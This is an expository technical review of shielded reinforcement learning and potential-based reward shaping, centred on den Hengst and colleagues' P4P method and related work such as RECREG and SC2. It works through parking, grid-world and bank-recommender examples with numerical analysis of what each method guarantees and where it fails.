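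The printed procedure for finding the distances, which also appears in den Hengst's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023), needs some correction. As written, it gives every state a distance of 1, because it compares the goal with all combinations of facts, including those that are impossible in that state. If it considered only possible combinations, it could run forever when an action leaves the game state unchanged. The paper's definition of the distances is clear, though, and an ordinary breadth-first search backwards from the goal computes them correctly. The researchers note that any shortest-path method works.

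The calculation usually takes little computation because the game includes only what matters for the rules. In a very large game, the program can calculate each game state's distance when the agent first visits it.

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Observe the state s and look up the actions that the shield permits in the current game state g.
2. Choose one of them, normally the one with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one.
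3. Take the action and observe the reward r and the new state s'.
4. Use the labels of the state and action to move the game from g to g'.
5. Update the policy with the reward r + γΦ(g') − Φ(g).

### The parking example

With c = 1, the safe game states have these distances and potentials:

| Situation | Rule's memory state | Distance | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside, gate closed | Waiting | 3 | 0 |
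| Inside, gate open | Waiting | 2 | 1 |
| Inside, gate open | Opened | 2 | 1 |
| Outside | Opened | 1 | 2 |

The second and third rows differ because the rule's automaton reads the gate's position together with the agent's next action, so its memory is one step behind. The distance outside is 1 rather than 0 because the agent must take one more action there to complete the goal.

With γ = 0.95, the shaping rewards are:

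- pressing the button when the gate is closed: 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95
- driving out: 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.90
- pressing the button again when the gate is already open: 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05
- the final action outside: 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.10

The agent therefore gets clear feedback on its first useful action and loses a little reward for a needless one. It learns nothing about driving at the closed gate because the shield blocks that action.

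### What the distance theorems cover

Two theorems justify assigning higher potentials to shorter distances. Both concern tasks in which the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the symbolic goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.

According to one theorem, an action that reaches the goal immediately has a higher Q-value under the best safe policy than any action that does not, because the immediate reward is 1 and a later reward of 1 is worth at most γ.

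The other theorem compares actions that leave some distance to the goal. If action a leads to a game state closer to the goal than action a' does, a has the higher Q-value. With γ = 0.95, for example, an action that leaves a distance of 2 has a Q-value of 0.95² = 0.903, and one that leaves a distance of 3 has a Q-value of 0.857. This theorem holds only if the rules and the goal refer only to the agent's own actions. The agent then controls every move in the game, and n game moves take exactly n real actions.

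Once the rules mention the environment, a single game move can take many real steps. An action that leaves two game moves of 20 steps each has a Q-value of 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.129. An action that leaves three moves of one step each has a higher Q-value, 0.857, although its distance is greater. The parking example falls outside the theorem because its rule mentions the gate. Den Hengst and colleagues present these results as illustrative cases that inspired the algorithm. P4P preserves the best policy without relying on these results, since the invariance theorem for potential-based shaping allows any potentials.

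### What P4P guarantees about the best policy

The agent cannot take actions that the shield blocks, so the invariance theorem applies to the smaller MDP that contains only permitted actions. P4P preserves the best policy in that MDP. In the two-route example, that policy takes the safe route, with a return of 0.698, whatever potentials the designer uses. If the shield also blocks harmless actions, the best permitted policy can be worse than the best safe policy, and shaping cannot make up the difference.

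On a poster also called *Planning for Potential*, den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues write that P4P "nullifies costs for being safe". That can be true of the extra training time, but the agent still loses return when a rule lengthens the shortest path.

The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends, and the published algorithm has no special rule for the last step. In the parking example, the three steps of the best route earn shaping rewards of

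0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.95² × 0.10 = 1.715

This is 0.95³ times the final potential of 2. With a final potential of zero, the sum would be zero.

The remainder is mostly harmless if every episode ends at the goal, because it shrinks with each extra step and so favours short routes. But it can change the best policy if the designer has chosen the wrong goal. Suppose the task's true reward is 1 for switching off the engine inside the car park, which ends the episode, and only 0.5 for leaving. The best policy is to switch it off at once, for a return of 1. If the designer has entered "outside" as the goal, leaving returns 0.5 × 0.95² + 1.715 = 2.166, and the agent learns to leave. Den Hengst and colleagues state that the best policy stays the same even if the goal is incorrect. For episodic tasks, this is true only if the program sets the final potential to zero, which takes one extra line of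 code.

The published algorithm also trains the policy on s and s' but not on g, although both the permitted actions and the potentials depend on g. As with the product MDP, the designer should add g to the agent's observations unless the raw state already records the relevant history.

### Choosing the constant c

One way to set c is to divide an estimate of the highest possible reward by the initial distance. In the parking example with a reward of 1, this gives c = 1/3. Every potential then stays below the highest reward, which fits the range that Müller and Kudenko derived for such tasks.

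The other way is to estimate c during training from the reward that the agent loses while making progress. In the researchers' example, each step gives a reward of −1 and success gives 20. The agent needs three steps for the first game move, for a total reward of −3, and two steps for the second, for a total of −1 + 20 = 19. The program stores the total reward for each game move, averages these totals and reverses the sign. The first move gives c = 3. The program must leave the successful move out of the average, because including it would give (−3 + 19)/2 = 8, so c would be −8 and the agent would be rewarded for moving away from the goal.

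If most rewards are zero, there are no costs to average, so the researchers shift all rewards to zero or below before estimating c, for example by subtracting 1 from each.

Changing c changes all the potentials, so it is safer to update c only between episodes and to recalculate the shaping rewards of any stored steps.

### The grid-world experiment

Den Hengst and colleagues first tested P4P in a small grid from Alshiekh and colleagues' work. The agent receives a reward of 1 once it has visited four areas in the right order. The rule forbids it from entering certain grey squares. The goal was for all four area facts to hold. The abstract model was exact, so the distance changed with every step of real progress.

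The agents used tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.95. The probability of a random action fell from 0.2 to 0.01 over 10,000 episodes. The researchers trained each kind of agent with ten random seeds and compared P4P with a shielded agent and an unshielded agent, neither of which received shaping rewards.

All the agents eventually found the shortest route they were allowed to take, but P4P found it significantly sooner than the other two. The researchers estimated the average cost of a game move at 0.008, which implies a safe tour of about 125 actions. At γ = 0.95, the reward at the end of such a tour is worth only about 0.002 at the start, so it is not surprising that earlier feedback helped.

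They also tried two fixed values for c, 0.00001 and 2. The agent learned faster with either value than when c was estimated during training, because it did not have to wait for a usable estimate. A tiny bonus is enough because the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, even if the difference is small. Before the agent first reaches the goal, all the task rewards it has seen are zero, so even a bonus of 0.00001 can determine which action it picks.

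On such a long route, P4P's potentials have the same drawback that Müller and Kudenko found in evenly rising potentials. After 20 steps of progress, even a useful step earns a negative shaping reward. The agents still learned quickly, so the drawback does not seem serious in a grid of this size.

### The bank recommender

The second experiment is much closer to a practical use. An agent talks to a simulated bank customer and has to recommend a suitable product. It has 38 actions to choose from. Each state consists of 136 true-or-false values that describe the conversation so far and the agent's beliefs about the customer. There are about 9 × 10⁴⁰ possible states, so the agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The agent receives a reward of −1 each turn, and 20 at the end if it has met the customer's need for information.

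The rules came from a real regulatory document. The researchers extracted every statement about conversations between a bank and its customers, and translated them into LTL with the help of two experts:

| Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| 1. After recommending a product, explain the expected result until the customer understands it | G(recommend → ((explain ∨ recommend) W understood)) |
| 2. After disclosing the customer's profile, do not recommend until the customer has verified it | G(disclose → (¬recommend W verified)) |
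| 3. Do not recommend a product that deviates from the risk profile until the customer confirms the deviation | ¬deviate W confirmed |
| 4. Do not recommend until the customer's objective is known | ¬recommend W objective |
| 5. Do not recommend until the profile has been disclosed | ¬recommend W disclose |
| 6. Do not recommend until the need for the analysis has been explained | ¬recommend W explain need |

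Only rules 5 and 6 are entirely about the agent's actions, so the distance theorem does not cover the full set of rules. The symbolic goal was "recommend", which any permitted recommendation reaches, including a bad one. The agent must therefore learn from the task reward which product suits the customer.

The researchers trained five agents of each kind on 30,000 conversations and tested them on 500 new conversations after every thousand. To separate the effects of the shield and the shaping, they tested each with and without the other. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals:

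| Agent | Violations | Turns per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield, no shaping | 80.2 ± 11.4% | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Shaping only | 74.0 ± 7.5% | 9.5 ± 1.6 |
| Shield only | 0% | 11.9 ± 1.7 |
| Shield and shaping (P4P) | 0% | 10.0 ± 1.6 |

The agent with only a shield obeyed every rule but never met the customer's need in the tests, so its accuracy was 0.00. Its average reward was −11.93, which is just the penalty for the turns it took. The agent with neither a shield nor shaping had an accuracy of 65.8% and a reward of 5.43. Den Hengst and colleagues report that P4P had an accuracy comparable to this second agent's, with no violations.

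Shaping alone hardly affected the violation rate, which was 74% instead of 80%, with overlapping confidence intervals. This agrees with the theory, since potential-based shaping does not make a profitable violation less attractive. Shaping alone did significantly improve accuracy on the task, from 65.8% to about 80%, as calculated from the average reward of 6.43 and the 9.49 turns. However, the published algorithm defines potentials only for safe game states, so this agent must have used some other value after a violation, which could also have affected its results.

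P4P's advantage over the shield alone grew as the researchers added rules, perhaps because the later rules lengthened the shortest play in the game. This explanation assumes that the abstract model lets the customer supply any fact at any turn. With rules 1 to 4, the shortest play then has one move, because the agent can recommend as soon as it knows the objective. Every safe game state has the same distance and potential, so shaping adds nothing. Rules 5 and 6 lengthen the shortest play to three moves: explain the need for the analysis, disclose the profile and, once the customer has verified it, recommend. The potential rises from 0 to c to 2c along this play, so the agent receives two signals of progress before it can recommend.

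The formula for c gives about 6.7 for a distance of three and a highest reward of 20. The researchers tested fixed values of 1 and 8. Agents with c = 8 learned faster, but the final rewards, accuracies and numbers of turns did not differ significantly.

### How strong the evidence is

The bank experiment shows that a shield can make a task unlearnable under given training settings, and that a simple progress signal can make it learnable again. It is less clear how much of this success depends on planning, because the only other shielded agent had no extra reward. If the abstract model was as permissive as in the calculation above, the planner's guidance amounted to explaining the need for the analysis and disclosing the profile. A fixed bonus for each of these two actions might have worked as well, although it would need to be designed carefully to avoid changing the best policy.

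The shielded agent's failure may also have a technical cause. The deep Q-network update in the paper uses the highest Q-value over all actions in the next state. If the program included blocked actions in that maximum, the agent could never correct its estimates for them, because it never tries them. In a task where each turn gives a reward of -1, an untested estimate near zero can exceed the estimates for all permitted actions and distort what the agent learns. Comparing this update with one restricted to permitted actions would test this explanation.

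The experiment was not a hard test of the shield's ability to look ahead. The agent can keep all six rules by holding back a recommendation or continuing to explain, so it can't get trapped as the car does on the ramp. The customer was simulated, and a person had to supply the goal, the labels and the rules. ING Bank, which employed den Hengst, funded the study.

Den Hengst and colleagues conclude that P4P makes an agent safe with a negligible loss in performance. The accuracy figures support this better than the number of turns does. P4P's conversations were 2.3 turns longer on average than those of the agent with no shield and no shaping. P4P would need an accuracy 11.4 percentage points higher to earn the same reward. There were only five agents of each kind, and the confidence intervals for the number of turns overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

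No other group appears to have published a replication of either experiment, though *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) cites P4P. The closest later test is the grid in which Goodall and Belardinelli shaped the cost of a shielded agent's backup policy, with mixed results. Their potentials measured how close the agent was to a violation, whereas P4P's measure how close it is to its goal, so their results provide little evidence about P4P. They also think the kind of shield P4P uses is practical only for known environments or simple rules.

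In his thesis, den Hengst describes a study of ventilator settings for intensive-care patients. He restricted an agent to settings that follow medical guidelines and found no benefit from adding a further reward signal. He suggests that the training data may already have been rich enough, or that the extra reward did not help with the main objective of reducing deaths within 90 days.

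## What the abstract transition model must get right

P4P's two uses of its abstract transition model, blocking actions and measuring distances, place very different demands on it.

A shield needs a model that includes every transition that can happen in the environment, because a single omitted transition can lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) therefore requires the model to be conservative, which means that it may also include transitions that can't happen. A conservative model can still be coarse, with finitely many states for an environment that has infinitely many.

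A potential only has to be a useful hint. The invariance theorem holds for any potential, so an error in the model can slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

### One model with two errors

Suppose the car in the parking example may drive only while the gate is open. It starts in a yard with the gate closed. Pressing a button opens the gate for the rest of the episode. To leave, the car must roll onto a ramp, where it can only drive forward. A sensor on the ramp also opens the gate, but it fails 1% of the time. Leaving gives a reward of 1, a violation ends the episode without a reward, and γ = 0.95.

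The table compares shields built from three versions of the model. One version leaves out the transition in which the sensor fails. Another adds a transition that never happens, in which an open gate closes while the car is rolling.

| Model | What the shield blocks | Best permitted policy | Return | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Rolling while the gate is closed | Press, roll, drive | 0.903 | None |
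| Missing transition | Nothing | Roll, drive | 0.941 | 1% of episodes |
| Spurious transition | Rolling at any time | Stay in the yard | 0 | None |

When the abstract model omits this transition, skipping the button gives a higher return, so a well-trained agent takes the risk in every episode, not just occasionally.

The spurious transition causes no violations, but the car never leaves. If the designer also assumes the car can slip from the yard onto the ramp by itself, no action is safe even at the start, so no shield exists. The designer at least learns this before training begins.

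Suppose the shield is correct and the designer uses the faulty models only for potentials, which rise by 0.4 with each move towards the exit. In the correct model, the permitted route takes three moves, so pressing the button earns a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. In the model with the missing transition, the exit is two moves away whether the gate is open or closed, so pressing the button earns no shaping reward. The model with the spurious transition gives the same distances if the planner assumes favourable outcomes and ignores the shield. With either faulty model, the agent must discover the button without help from shaping, but the best permitted policy still returns 0.903.

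P4P plans only over permitted actions, so with the spurious transition it would find no route to the exit and could not compute distances to it. A designer can avoid this by using a cautious model for the shield and a more realistic one for the potentials.

### Labels, merged states and unlikely routes

Even a perfect model can't prevent a violation if the labelling function labels a closed gate as open. If a camera makes this mistake once in 10,000 exits, the chance of at least one mistake in 5,000 exits is 39%. The training log may still show no violations, because the program that counts them uses the same labels. Detecting such errors requires an independent check, such as a person reviewing recordings. The problem is harder for labels like "the customer has understood" in the bank example, which software has to infer from a conversation.

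Another problem arises when one abstract state covers situations with different futures. According to *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021), merging two states preserves expected costs if every action has the same cost in both states and the same probability of leading to each abstract state.

Suppose a robot's model has a single state for the wet and dry parts of a corridor. Driving fast causes a crash 20% of the time on wet floor and never on dry floor. A conservative model without probabilities must include a possible crash in the merged state, so the shield also blocks fast driving on dry floor. A model with probabilities might use the average, 10%, and a shield that accepts risks up to 15% would then permit fast driving on wet floor. If the model were instead used to define a shaping potential, the merger would only give wet and dry floor the same potential.

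When P4P's distances depend on a very unlikely route, the agent can still easily start that route and be rewarded for doing so. Den Hengst and colleagues expect such routes to have little effect. Suppose that a robot in a lobby can reach the roof in two moves by lift or five by stairs, and that the lift works on only 1% of attempts. If the robot can turn back on the stairs, the first landing is three moves from the roof in the model: back to the lobby, into the lift and up. With c = 0.5, the robot gets a shaping reward of 0.475 for entering the lift and −0.475 for starting up the stairs. With a reward of 1 on the roof, the true returns are 0.16 by lift and 0.81 by stairs. The robot will eventually learn to take the stairs, but the shaping rewards initially favour the lift.

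### Growth in size

Combining rules multiplies their memory states. Each of the six bank rules needs two memory states besides "violated", so together they have up to 2⁶ = 64 combinations without a violation. Adding ten rules of the same kind raises this to 65,536. With an abstract model of 100 states, the safety game could have about 6.6 million states. The program also has to check the possible combinations of facts in each state, and 12 true-or-false facts have 4,096 combinations. These are upper limits, since many combinations never occur.

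Könighofer and colleagues note that computing a shield in advance can take a long time and produce a huge table, because the program has to analyse every action in every reachable state. An alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the agent is between decisions. This calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so the method suits agents that can safely stop and wait. Another group limited how many steps ahead its shields checked and enforced 43 safety properties in 31 Atari games. A shield with such a limit can miss a trap beyond it.

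### Finding and repairing errors

Observing a transition that the model does not allow proves the model wrong, but this can happen too late to avoid breaking a rule. In the parking example, the program detects the missing transition when the gate stays closed, but the car is already on the ramp, where its only action breaks the rule. Handing control to a person helps only if a safe action remains.

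Testing can bound the risk of a missing transition. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 300 independent attempts is about 5%. To rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the designer needs about 30,000 attempts without seeing the transition. Spurious transitions are harder to remove, because no number of observations proves that an event is impossible, and a shield blocks the actions that would provide the relevant data.

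A designer can add an observed transition to the model and recompute the shield. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) automates a related process. The agent alternates between exploring and training on stored experience, and the training teaches it to avoid actions that may lead back to unsafe states it has already visited. This can reduce repeated accidents but does not prevent the first one.

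Könighofer and colleagues describe Justified Speculative Control, Fulton and Platzer's fallback for when the environment departs from the model. Until that happens, the agent must choose actions that a verified monitor permits. Afterwards, the safety proof no longer applies, and the agent may choose other actions, including unsafe ones. The designer can guide the agent back to where the proof applies by including the distance to the modelled states in the learning process.

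### Experiments with a faulty knowledge graph

*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) compared rewards and action filters based on the same knowledge graph, a set of facts such as "key opens door". In the main task, an agent in a small grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it receives a task reward only at the end. The agents trained with PPO for 120,000 steps.

The shaping potential added 0.5 for carrying the key, 1 for having an open door in view and 0.5 for having the goal in view. Each part counted only if the graph contained the matching fact. A mask filtered the actions of picking up and opening objects. If the graph listed objects suitable for one of these actions, the mask blocked that action on all other objects.

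Syed varied how many of the three essential facts the graph contained and whether they were true. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, averaged over 15 training runs, and higher scores mean faster learning. Agents without a graph scored 0.39. The last column, from a separate test with random actions, gives the percentage of opportunities to pick up the key or open the door that the mask blocked.

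| Essential facts in the graph | Shaping | Mask | Essential actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three true | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Two true | 0.52 | 0.34 | 28.6% |
| One true | 0.53 | 0.27 | 53.3% |
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 | 81.6% |
| Three false | 0.42 | 0.00 | 81.6% |

The mask was better with complete knowledge but worse than no graph when even one fact was missing. With three false facts, the mask blocked the actions the agent needed, even though it blocked only 13% of all actions, compared with 26% when the facts were true.

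Syed also tested a soft mask, which makes disapproved actions less likely instead of blocking them. With two true facts, it raised the success rate from 45% to 67%. With all three, it lowered the rate from 100% to 89%. A soft mask would not suit a strict safety rule, because the agent could still take a forbidden action.

These results are strong evidence that a filter can make a task impossible by blocking too much. They do not test the more dangerous error of blocking too little, because the task had no safety rule and the mask only removed actions that seemed useless. The mask's failures therefore resemble those of a shield with spurious transitions. They also depend on the mask treating a missing fact as a reason to block an action, and Syed acknowledges that other masks might be less brittle.

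The evidence that false knowledge is harmless for shaping is weaker. When Syed replaced "the agent can pick up the key" with a false fact, the agent stopped receiving a reward for the key but did not start receiving one for a useless object. False facts therefore mostly removed the shaping reward, so these agents unsurprisingly performed like agents without a graph. A harder test would use potentials that reward moves away from the goal.

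### Incomplete and incorrect plans

Plans can mislead an agent more actively, because they may reward steps that it should not take. In early experiments, a flawed plan sometimes left an agent worse off than no plan. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, studied four kinds of error:

- the plan leaves out an important step;
- it includes an unnecessary step;
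- a step is ambiguous, such as "pick up a key" when only one key opens the next door;
- the steps are in the wrong order.

In one task, a household robot needs two keys to open two doors and must recharge before it reaches the goal. A designer who does not know how much charge the robot starts with may put the charging step in the wrong place or include it too often.

If the potential rises evenly along a plan, the later steps of a long plan also earn negative shaping rewards. With γ = 0.95, this happens at every step after the twentieth, and unnecessary steps count toward those twenty.

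Müller and colleagues therefore use a potential proportional to bᵏ, where k is the number of completed plan steps and b is greater than 1/γ. They calculate how many actions an agent can take after completing a plan step before its total shaping reward, including the reward for completing that step, becomes negative. With an evenly rising potential and γ = 0.95, the agent can take about 12 actions after moving from step 1 to step 2 but none after moving from step 10 to step 11. With b = 2 and the same γ, it can take about 12 after any step.

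Choosing b involves a trade-off. The researchers scale the potential so that it never exceeds the goal reward. In a 20-step plan with b = 2 and a goal reward of 1, the potential after the first step is only about 0.000002, which a neural network may not distinguish from zero. With b = 1.2 it is 0.03, but the agent can then take only about two more steps before its shaping total turns negative.

Müller and colleagues report that their method handled all four kinds of error and outperformed ASGRL, a hierarchical method designed for imperfect plans. They also found that ordinary plan-based shaping could match ASGRL if the potentials met the theoretical requirements, including being zero at the end of each episode. Some of the earlier poor results may therefore have come from how researchers implemented shaping, as well as from errors in the plans.

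### Whether wrong shaping is harmless in finite time

The invariance theorem does not limit how long an agent needs to recover from misleading rewards. Müller and Kudenko found that even correct potentials can fail to work within a realistic training time when the initial Q-values do not suit the rewards.

Syed found a similar failure with a tabular Q-learning agent. Its success rate was 53% without shaping, but 2% or less with correct facts and shaping at all five reward scales tested, from 0.1 to 2. Syed used only five training runs per scale, but the difference is very large. Syed attributes much of the damage to large and variable shaping rewards. Another possible explanation, based on Wiewiora's equivalence, is that the potentials may in effect raise the initial Q-values so far that the agent spends a long time trying unrewarding actions before it corrects its estimates.

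Wrong shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can worsen the policy an agent has when training stops. A correct shield limits the damage to slower training and lower task return. Without one, an agent that learns safe behaviour from a penalty may also visit the hazard more often while it recovers from the wrong shaping.

### Models that contain probabilities

Unlike P4P's shield, methods that permit a limited amount of risk need a model with transition probabilities.

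Simão and colleagues ask for a model of only the variables that affect safety. The designer starts with the variables that determine the cost, adds every variable that influences them, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The model must include the transition probabilities and costs for all of these variables. For a robot arm that can overheat, the model could record how often the motor ran in the last hour and leave out the position of the target. If 5 of 20 true-or-false variables affect safety, the model has 32 states instead of about a million. If every variable affects safety, the model is as large as the original.

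A policy based only on this small model is safe but can miss rewards. In the researchers' example, the agent reaches one of two situations that differ only in their rewards. Action a costs 1 in both. In the first situation, a earns 1 and action b earns nothing. In the second, these rewards are swapped. If the situations are equally likely and the expected cost may be at most 0.1, a policy that cannot distinguish them earns 0.5. The best policy that can distinguish them earns 0.6 by taking a 20% of the time in the first situation and always taking b in the second.

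The better policy depends on a probability that the safety model leaves out. If the agent wrongly estimates that the situation where action a earns reward occurs 20% of the time, it will take a there half the time, and its true expected cost will be 0.25. Simão and colleagues therefore distinguish between the safe policy from the safety model and the potentially better policy from the full model, which has no safety guarantee by itself. Their algorithm can switch from cautious to reward-seeking behaviour during training without exceeding the limit. This guarantee covers only expected cost and assumes that the safety model is correct.

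*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a shield for rules about probabilities. One such rule requires that, with probability at least 90%, the agent always remains in states from which it can stay safe forever with probability at least 60%. The designer must supply the states, labels and transition probabilities, which the program uses to calculate the achievable probabilities of keeping the rule from each state.

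The agent then chooses its actions and a target probability for each possible next state. The average of these targets must be at least the current target. If the current target is 0.9, an action that leads to two states with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 can have targets of 0.6 and 1, because 0.6/4 + 3/4 = 0.9. If the true probabilities are 1/2 each, the average is only 0.8. The guarantee can therefore fail when the model's probabilities are wrong, even if it includes every possible transition.

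If the model is correct, the method keeps the agent within the rule throughout training and still allows the best policy that satisfies the rule. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, including a Pacman game on a 15-by-19 grid. They left the coins out of the safety model because coins affect only the reward, and including them could have doubled the number of states for each coin. Even without coins and with only one ghost, the safety model had more than 100,000 states.

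A designer can enforce some rules without a model of the environment. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* gives the example of a robot that may break down if it turns right twice in a row. A filter can enforce a ban on consecutive right turns by remembering the robot's last action. But the designer still needs to know the environment to tell whether the robot can learn the best unrestricted policy under the ban, because the paper's test for this assumes a fully known environment with deterministic actions.

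## Learning the abstract model instead of writing it

A designer who cannot write a reliable abstract transition model may want the agent to learn one from experience. For a safety rule, however, the most informative experiences are violations. In the parking example, the ramp sensor fails 1% of the time, but until the first failure, the car's records look the same as if the sensor never failed. An agent with no prior knowledge can therefore learn that this route is unsafe only by observing a violation, either its own or another agent's.

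Learning how often the sensor fails takes more violations. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 1,500 attempts, and about 15 of them will break the rule.

Some data and assumptions reduce the number of violations that the agent itself has to cause:

- Records can come from a simulator or from other agents. If 100 cars share their records, each needs only 15 attempts.
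- A designer who knows that the sensor can fail, but not how often, can shield against the failure without any data.
- If all ramps work alike, one violation teaches the agent about every ramp.
- If a cautious policy is already known to be safe, the agent can explore and return to that policy when the risk rises.

### A backup policy and a risk budget

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, uses the last of these ideas. The designer sets a limit ε on the probability that an episode breaks the rule. Each step uses the agent's task policy and its backup policy, which only tries to avoid violations:

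1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates how likely a violation would be if the agent took this action and then followed the backup policy for the rest of the episode.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.

The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the limit ε. With a limit of 10% and episodes of ten steps, each threshold could be 1%. According to the published theorem, the agent then stays within the limit whatever the task policy proposes, provided the backup policy would do so if used alone from the start.

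The proof does not count the risk of the backup policy's own actions. Suppose the first of the ten steps carries an unavoidable risk of 9%. The shield rejects every proposal and the backup policy acts, which the theorem permits. If the task policy then takes a risk of 0.99% on each of the other nine steps, the total risk is 16.8%. To stay within the limit, the designer has to subtract the backup policy's initial risk from the budget before dividing the rest among the steps.

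Goodall and Belardinelli consider an equal division too cautious in practice. They keep a running budget and subtract only the risk of a violation on the next step. The theorem does not cover this version, which can exceed the limit. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to a safe place or to a place where the backup policy fails 20% of the time. Its total risk is 10%, but none of that is immediate, so an agent that reaches the safe place still has its full budget of 10%. If it then takes another such action, the overall risk is 15%.

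The task policy must also learn not to propose actions that the shield rejects. RECREG gives each rejected action a Q-value of zero, which works if task rewards are never negative. In one test task, however, the only reward is a penalty of 1 for some actions. A rejected action's value of zero is then at least as high as that of any permitted action, so the convergence proof does not apply to this task.

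### Three levels of knowledge

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the program estimates the risk in step 2.

In the exact mode, the designer supplies all the transition probabilities but not the rewards. Before training starts, the program calculates the safest possible backup policy and the risk of every action, so the limit on violations applies from the agent's first step.

In the model-based mode, the program estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action, then uses these estimates to calculate the risk over the next H steps. The limit holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of visits grows with the number of states and with the square of H divided by the permitted error.

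That number can be very large. One of the test tasks, Bridge Crossing, is a 20-by-20 grid with lava and has 2,000 combinations of state and action. With the researchers' settings, the formula in their proof requires about 38 billion visits to each combination. Some of these actions lead into the lava, so an agent that collects all the data itself must break the rule many times before the guarantee applies.

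Looking only H steps ahead also assumes that if an action is too risky, the risk can be detected within H steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time. The assumption can fail when bad luck builds up slowly. In their Media Streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, and H is 5. A buffer with ten packets cannot run empty in five steps, so the estimated risk is zero. Over unlimited time, however, a run of bad luck long enough to empty it is certain to occur. This matters little in the experiment because episodes last only 40 steps.

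In the model-free mode, the program keeps a table of the estimated risk of each action instead of estimating transition probabilities. It corrects the table after every step. If the step broke the rule, the program moves its estimate for that action towards 1. Otherwise, it moves the estimate towards the risk of the backup policy's action in the next state. The limit is guaranteed to hold only once the estimates have converged, which in theory requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

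In the parking example, suppose that all estimates start at zero, each update corrects a tenth of the error, and the threshold is 0.5%. When the sensor first fails, the car breaks the rule, and the estimated risk of driving from the ramp with the gate closed rises to 10%. The estimated risk of rolling onto the ramp is still zero, because the program updated it before the violation. It rises to 1% only when the sensor fails again, and by then the car is back on the ramp and has to break the rule a second time. From then on, the shield stops the car from rolling onto the ramp while the gate is closed. Learning to do this takes 200 attempts on average.

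### Violations and returns

The table gives results for four tasks with small enough state spaces to store in tables. Each cell contains the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the task return. Both are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. (The published table labels the last column's results only "RECREG", which appears to mean the model-free mode.)

| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
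| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media Streaming | 96% | 95.1% / −21.4 | 98.5% / −22.9 | 96.1% / −21.7 |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 100% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 | 99.8% / 1.00 |
| Coloured grid with bombs | 99% | 99.7% / 26.3 | 99.6% / 23.2 | 97.9% / 26.5 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% / 0.995 | 98.4% / 0.063 | 89.4% / 0.912 |

In the bomb task, an agent that enters a bomb square must reach a different kind of square within ten steps and stay there. The model-free mode met the required safety for this task, which an appendix lists as 97.5%.

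The differences are clearest in Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states. With exact knowledge, the agent almost always got the food and avoided the ghost. With estimated probabilities, it was nearly as safe but hardly ever got the food, perhaps because poor estimates made the shield reject too many actions. With learned risk estimates, it usually got the food but broke the rule in about one episode in ten. A standard Lagrangian agent, TRPO-Lag, was just as safe and had a higher return of 0.981. RECREG's advantage therefore depends heavily on what the designer already knows.

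These figures describe the end of training, so they do not show how many violations the agents needed in order to learn. In Mini Pacman, the model-based mode ran about ten times slower than the other two modes when it calculated risks exactly, and about 100 times slower when it estimated them from simulated runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, a method related to SC2. RECREG had the higher return on all four tasks. In theory, ProbShield still allows the best policy under the overall limit, but choosing risk levels as well as actions makes learning harder.

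The version for tasks with images replaces the tables with DreamerV3, an existing system that trains a neural network to predict future observations. At each step, the program simulates 512 possible futures and rejects an action if more than 1% of them contain a violation. This version has no firm guarantee, because the predictions may be wrong and a fixed threshold of 1% per step does not limit the risk over a whole episode.

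It still reduced violations. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the violation rate fell from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 steps without a loss of return. In the driving task CarGoal1, it fell from 8.4% to 0.4% of steps, but the return also fell, from 17.4 to 7.6. Each result is an average over five runs.

### Learning the rule's automaton

RECREG learns about the environment, but the designer still has to write the rule and the labelling function. Other methods learn an automaton from sequences of labels. They usually collect episodes, record whether each one succeeded, and search for a small automaton that accounts for the results. When a new episode contradicts the automaton, they learn a new one.

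DeepSynth, which Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Natasha Yogananda Jeppu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns the abstract model from sequences of labels. It gives the agent an extra reward for reaching new labels. This encourages exploration and provides more varied sequences to learn from, although reaching a new label doesn't always bring the agent closer to the goal.

In the four-room example, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.3 on its first visit to each room in an episode, and moving between rooms takes one action. An agent in room B can enter the goal room D immediately and earn 1.3. If it goes back through A and visits C before entering D, it earns 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95² × 1.3 = 1.458. The bonus therefore makes it better to move away from the goal first. A bonus that the agent could earn only once in all of training would not have this lasting effect.

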